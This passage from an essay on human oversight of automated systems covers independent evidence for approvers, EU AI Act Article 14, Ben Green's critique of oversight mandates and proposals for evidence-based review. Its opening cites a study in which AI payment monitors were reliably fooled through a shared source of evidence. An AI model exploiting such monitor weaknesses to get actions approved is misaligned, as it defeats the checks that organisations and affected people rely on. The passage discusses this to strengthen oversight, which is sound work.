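Approvers should also see evidence that the agent did not write. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a study of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors worked through a source of evidence they shared. Counting independent sources instead of the monitors' votes was equally safe and blocked only 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% under the best voting rule. The same reasoning should apply to people, so one manager who compares an invoice with a delivery note is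 a stronger check than two who read the same invoice.

### Oversight as a legal duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, disregard, override or reverse it, and intervene. They must also stay alert to automation bias, which the Act names explicitly.

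Article 14 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or in deciding who receives public benefits. It would probably not cover an agent that posts a wholesaler's bills. The Act's original timetable applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone that date to December 2027.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people mostly can't do what laws of this kind ask of them. He says the requirement then does harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe enough to use and shifts blame from those who chose it to the employee who was supposed to catch its mistakes. Green would require a public agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before going ahead. IBM has made a similar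 complaint about blame, which Hembree reports under the phrase "liability laundering".

The objection is strong where a law treats a person's presence as proof of safety. Article 14 requires more than a person's presence, because the developer must build a system that people can understand and stop. But warning people about automation bias does little to prevent it, as the pilots who shut down a healthy engine showed. Mitchell and colleagues also find that oversight rules barely address whether people can realistically meet them at each decision.

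Dropping the requirement would also cause problems. Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that the law already affects whether people stay in automated systems or are removed from them, often in problematic ways. A person with authority over a system can also be useful even if they need help to notice its errors. Rudge found the false sources in Deloitte's report, but only Deloitte and the department could correct it. Someone who wrongly loses a benefit likewise needs an official who can look at the evidence and restore the payment.

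Lawmakers could keep that power to intervene and still adopt Green's demand for evidence. An organisation would then have to show what share of realistic errors its reviewers find at their normal workload before counting human review as a safeguard.
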